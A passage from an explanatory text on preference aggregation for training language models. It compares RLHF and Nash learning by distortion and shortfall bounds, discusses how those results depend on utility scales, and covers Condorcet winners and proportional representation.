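| Serving all four coffees equally often | 1.12 |

Both methods that learned a single policy for everyone did worse by this measure than serving the coffees at random, although they raised average utility across the whole population. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups by judgement after looking at some of the data, so the gain might be smaller for groups chosen in advance.

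In these results, the simulated people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, which makes F infinite, and the theory gives no guarantee in that case. With a beta of 4, the worst-off group's distortion was 1.09 for the group algorithm and 1.27 for Nash learning. A second study used ratings from a language model playing different personas and found a similar advantage. Neither study used comparisons that people had actually made.

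### What the theorems assume about people

All these results about average utility assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that the same number means the same thing for everyone. The coffee study makes this assumption when it treats one person's top rating as equal to another's.

Other scales can reverse the result. If X and Y are the only options, the zero-one rule gives X an average utility of 0.6 and Y 0.4, because it removes the difference in strength that made Y better.

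Distortion also needs a zero point, because it is a ratio. If we add 0.1 to every utility in the 60-40 example, nobody's choices change, but the ratio for X falls from 0.66/0.40 = 1.65 to 0.76/0.50 = 1.52.

Someone who holds the preference-based view can do without the zero point if people have graded preferences that fit together and share a common unit. The average advantage of Y over X, for example, is 0.26 whatever constant we add. A second theorem by Brodkey and colleagues also depends only on differences. It applies to any policy that no alternative beats on average, and implies that

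shortfall ≤ (F − 1) × disagreement

The shortfall is how far the policy's average utility is below that of the best single policy. Disagreement is how much higher than the best single policy's average utility the average would be if everyone could have her own favourite. In the 60-40 example, disagreement is 0.72 − 0.66 = 0.06. With a beta of 5, the shortfall can be at most 1.53 × 0.06, or about 0.09. Always writing X would fall short by 0.26, so Nash learning can't produce that policy. With a beta of 50, the limit on the shortfall is about 1.4, which doesn't rule out any policy.

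If preferences have no degrees, there is no average utility to lose, and the theorems about distortion only describe what would follow if people had utilities. But the result that no fixed policy beats the learned one by much in comparisons still holds, because Brodkey and colleagues prove it without assuming anything about utilities.

### Standards that use only rankings

Majority support is the most familiar standard that uses only rankings. A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others, as the frank answer was in the Borda example. Without a penalty, Nash learning always chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one, whereas RLHF may not.

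Following the majority's preference can mean ignoring a large minority's. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider two responses with almost equal support. If 51% of people prefer the first, a model trained with either RLHF or Nash learning will always produce it, unless a penalty keeps the model close to the starting model. If two people in every hundred switch to the second, a model trained on the new preferences will always produce the second, with the same exception.

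A developer who values proportional representation would want the model to write the first response 51% of the time and the second 49%. With more than two responses, she could keep the output proportional by picking a person at random and having the model give that person's favourite response, a rule called random dictatorship.

The developer can't apply that rule using only the overall win rates, because populations with different favourites can produce the same win rates. Suppose half of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair is then tied, and B is nobody's favourite. If half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, every pair is still tied, but B is the favourite of half the population. She could tell these cases apart by asking people for their favourite.

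Kim and colleagues instead work out which shares are consistent with the win rates. Everyone whose favourite is response A prefers it to every other response, so their share can't be higher than A's lowest win rate. In the Borda example, this means the shares are at most 55% for the frank answer, 45% for the gentle one and 5% for the brief one, close to the true 55%, 40% and 5%. Their method guarantees each response at least some fraction of its supporters' share. It also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, and developers can adjust it to favour a Condorcet winner more strongly.

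Proportional representation also doesn't account for how strong people's preferences are. In the 60-40 example, the model would write X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time, for an average utility of 0.50, whereas always writing Y would give 0.66. The split would still be 60-40 if the minority cared only slightly which response it got.
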